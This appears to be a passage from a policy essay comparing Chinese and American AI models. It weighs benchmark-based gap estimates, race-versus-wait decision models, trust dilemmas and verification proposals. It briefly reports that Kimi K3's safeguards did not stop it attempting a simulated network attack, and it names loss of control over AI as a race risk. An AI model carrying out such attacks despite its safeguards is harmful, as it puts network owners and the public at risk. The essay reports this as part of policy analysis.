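CAISI, the US government's testing centre, measures the gap between Chinese and American models in months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the scores DeepSeek chose to report, the model matched American models released two months earlier. The results for V4 and GPT-5.5 show how the choice of tests can produce such a difference between estimates.

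| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing code) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| PortBench (translating programs, unpublished) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32%, partly estimated | 39 |

CAISI uses a formula like the one behind Epoch AI's index to combine its results, and gives equal weight to five fields. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4, which means its odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

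CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose them to fit a conclusion. Outsiders can't check PortBench, though, and The Decoder suspects that the centre has its own political agenda. NIST, its parent agency, describes the centre as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". That interest could bias the estimate in either direction, since a large gap makes American companies look good and a small one helps to justify spending on them. Epoch AI has no such mandate and gets a similar answer from its own index, on which Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023.

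CAISI next ran a full test of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall capability as equal to that of a model from December and its hacking ability as equal to that of one from February. Z.ai had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test. CAISI used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

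News coverage can make the gap between Chinese and American models look smaller than such tests do. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought Moonshot's new model could narrow the gap within "weeks". Three days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The analysts may have meant general ability, whereas the test covered only hacking.

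The successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, looks level with American models on one measure and months behind on another. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model scored above GPT-6 Astra, then seven weeks old, on Artificial Analysis' index in October. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well in hacking tests as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June.

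Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which introduces and translates a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a wider range of 3 to 12 months.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Best scores, three metrics | 1.4% to 6.8% |
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023, combined index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
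| DeepSeek's own scores | The same model | 2 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, all fields | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| CNAS, translated by Huxiu | Chinese AI in general | 3 to 12 months |

If the government in the two-choice example counts a rival as close when the gap is under six months, it would judge the rival close based on DeepSeek's own scores or CAISI's hacking result, but far behind based on CAISI's May result or Epoch AI's average. GLM-5.2's overall result puts the gap right at six months.

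### Scores, time, computing power and intent

A gap in scores can shrink while the gap in time stays the same, because scores bunch together as models approach 100%. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%, down from at least 17.5 points in May 2023. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called that the lowest on record, so it must be using a different measure. On an index with no upper limit, the gap in scores can grow while the gap in time stays the same. If the leader's progress speeds up from 15 points a year to 30, a rival that stays seven months behind falls from about 9 points behind to about 18.

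Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This figure and the seven-month average cover different periods and different groups of models, so comparing them does not show that China has nearly halved its delay.

Computing power determines how many copies of a model a country can run and how many experiments its researchers can do. Two countries with equally good models can have very different amounts of computing power. The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Private investment is only a rough guide to computing power, and it leaves out state funding, which matters more in China.

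A short delay doesn't show that the follower could take the lead, either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, finds that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, Chinese developers might stay a few months behind the leaders however fast the leaders advance, and slow down when the leaders do. None of these measurements is evidence of what the Chinese government intends to do with its models.

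### The dispute over the race

Critics of the race account focus on intent. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies promoted the idea of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) because it brought them contracts and helped them resist regulation. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Mateusz repeats the criticism that the commission cited no evidence that Beijing was seeking a decisive advantage through AGI.

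Transformer finds little sign of such a race in Chinese policy. China's AI+ Initiative, its main AI plan, is about applying AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. A serious state effort would need to gather the country's computing power into one project, and the government has not done this.

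This is reasonable evidence against a crash programme in early 2026. But the companies' motives don't show that their claim is false, and a plan for using AI in factories would be weak evidence about superintelligence anyway. The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing AGI. Official language has also changed since the spring. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, and China's account of a meeting between the two presidents that month said AI should stay "always under human control". Officials who write like this clearly take very advanced AI seriously, which could lead them to compete harder or to accept limits.

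The evidence of real competition holds even if there is no secret plan. The House report finds that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that China distributes them as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. According to Huxiu's translation, Chinese models can cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as American ones and are good enough to support intelligence analysis and military planning, although power use and delays limit their deployment. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the simulated network attack, which it completed in full in one of ten attempts, and an attacker can use that ability whatever Beijing intends.

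The House report uses the telecoms company Huawei as its example of why governments shouldn't wait. A congressional committee warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. Intentions can also change faster than a country can build data centres or train engineers, so a government that waits for proof of hostile intent may not have time to respond.

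The two-choice example can include this loss from waiting. At a 70% chance of a close rival, perfect information is worth 1.8. If waiting for it lowers the payoff by 3 when the rival is close and by nothing otherwise, the expected loss is 2.1, which is more than the information is worth, so the government should race. If waiting lowers the payoff by only 2, the expected loss is 1.4 and the government should wait. The Huawei case suggests that delay can cause large losses, but it is one case, which politicians chose because it supports their argument. The missile gap is an equally selective example for the other side.

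The two sides are partly arguing about different races. The House report's evidence concerns markets, security and dependence, and its recommendations include building an American open-weight alternative and tracking where Chinese models are used. Someone can accept all of that and still see no case for a crash programme to build superintelligence. A company whose products depend on a Chinese model has reason to worry even if a Chinese plan doesn't mention AGI.

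### False estimates that come true

The two-choice example treats the rival's position as fixed, but a rival may react. Suppose both countries face the same payoffs, and a "close" rival is one that is racing. Each would get 10 if both held back, but each will race, for a payoff of 4, if it thinks the chance that the other is racing is above 60%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma. If racing against a rival that held back paid 12 instead, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would then race whatever it believed about the other, so information about the other's choice would be worth nothing.

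Which game the countries are in depends on what winning is worth. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke an attack by the rival, a loss of control over the AI, or an extreme concentration of power at home. Someone who thought those dangers small could reasonably put the payoff from winning above 10. (Katzke also works at Convergence Analysis, so the paper and Mateusz's essay are not fully independent.)

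In a trust dilemma, a false estimate can become true because a country acts on it. One country wrongly believes that its rival is racing, so it races. The rival sees this and races too, and each gets a payoff of 4 when it could have had 10. The rival's racing can be weak evidence that the first country was right, though that country may take it as proof. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the rival would have raced anyway and a 60% chance that it would race only in response. Seeing it race should then raise the probability that it would have raced anyway from 30% to only 30/90, or 33%.

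The Bulletin argues that the missile gap sped up ICBM deployment by prompting an unnecessary American rush to build missiles. The later Soviet build-up is weaker evidence of a self-fulfilling estimate than it looks, because Soviet engineers were already designing a smaller missile in 1958, and the September 1961 estimate forecast that deployment would grow once that missile was ready.

Katzke and Futerman propose verification measures that would let each country check that the other is keeping an agreement to hold back on superintelligence. They expect this to work because a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That seems doubtful because companies train their most capable models to sell to ordinary customers, and the same model can write office software and break into networks. Inspectors might also learn secrets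 that help their own country.

Imperfect verification can still be useful. In the two-choice example, with a 70% chance of a close rival, a check that is right 80% of the time raises the expected payoff from 4 to 4.88, about half the benefit of perfect information. A check that is right less than about 61% of the time doesn't help in this example, because the government should race whatever the result.

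The simplest step would be for American and Chinese institutes to test published models together, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. If they agreed on the benchmarks and settings beforehand, they could resolve disputes like the one over DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's of eight. Checking unreleased models or a promise not to train them would require access to data centres and company records, which is much harder to negotiate. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The United States also announced a channel for AI incidents, which could help prevent misunderstandings but wouldn't let either side check what the other is building.
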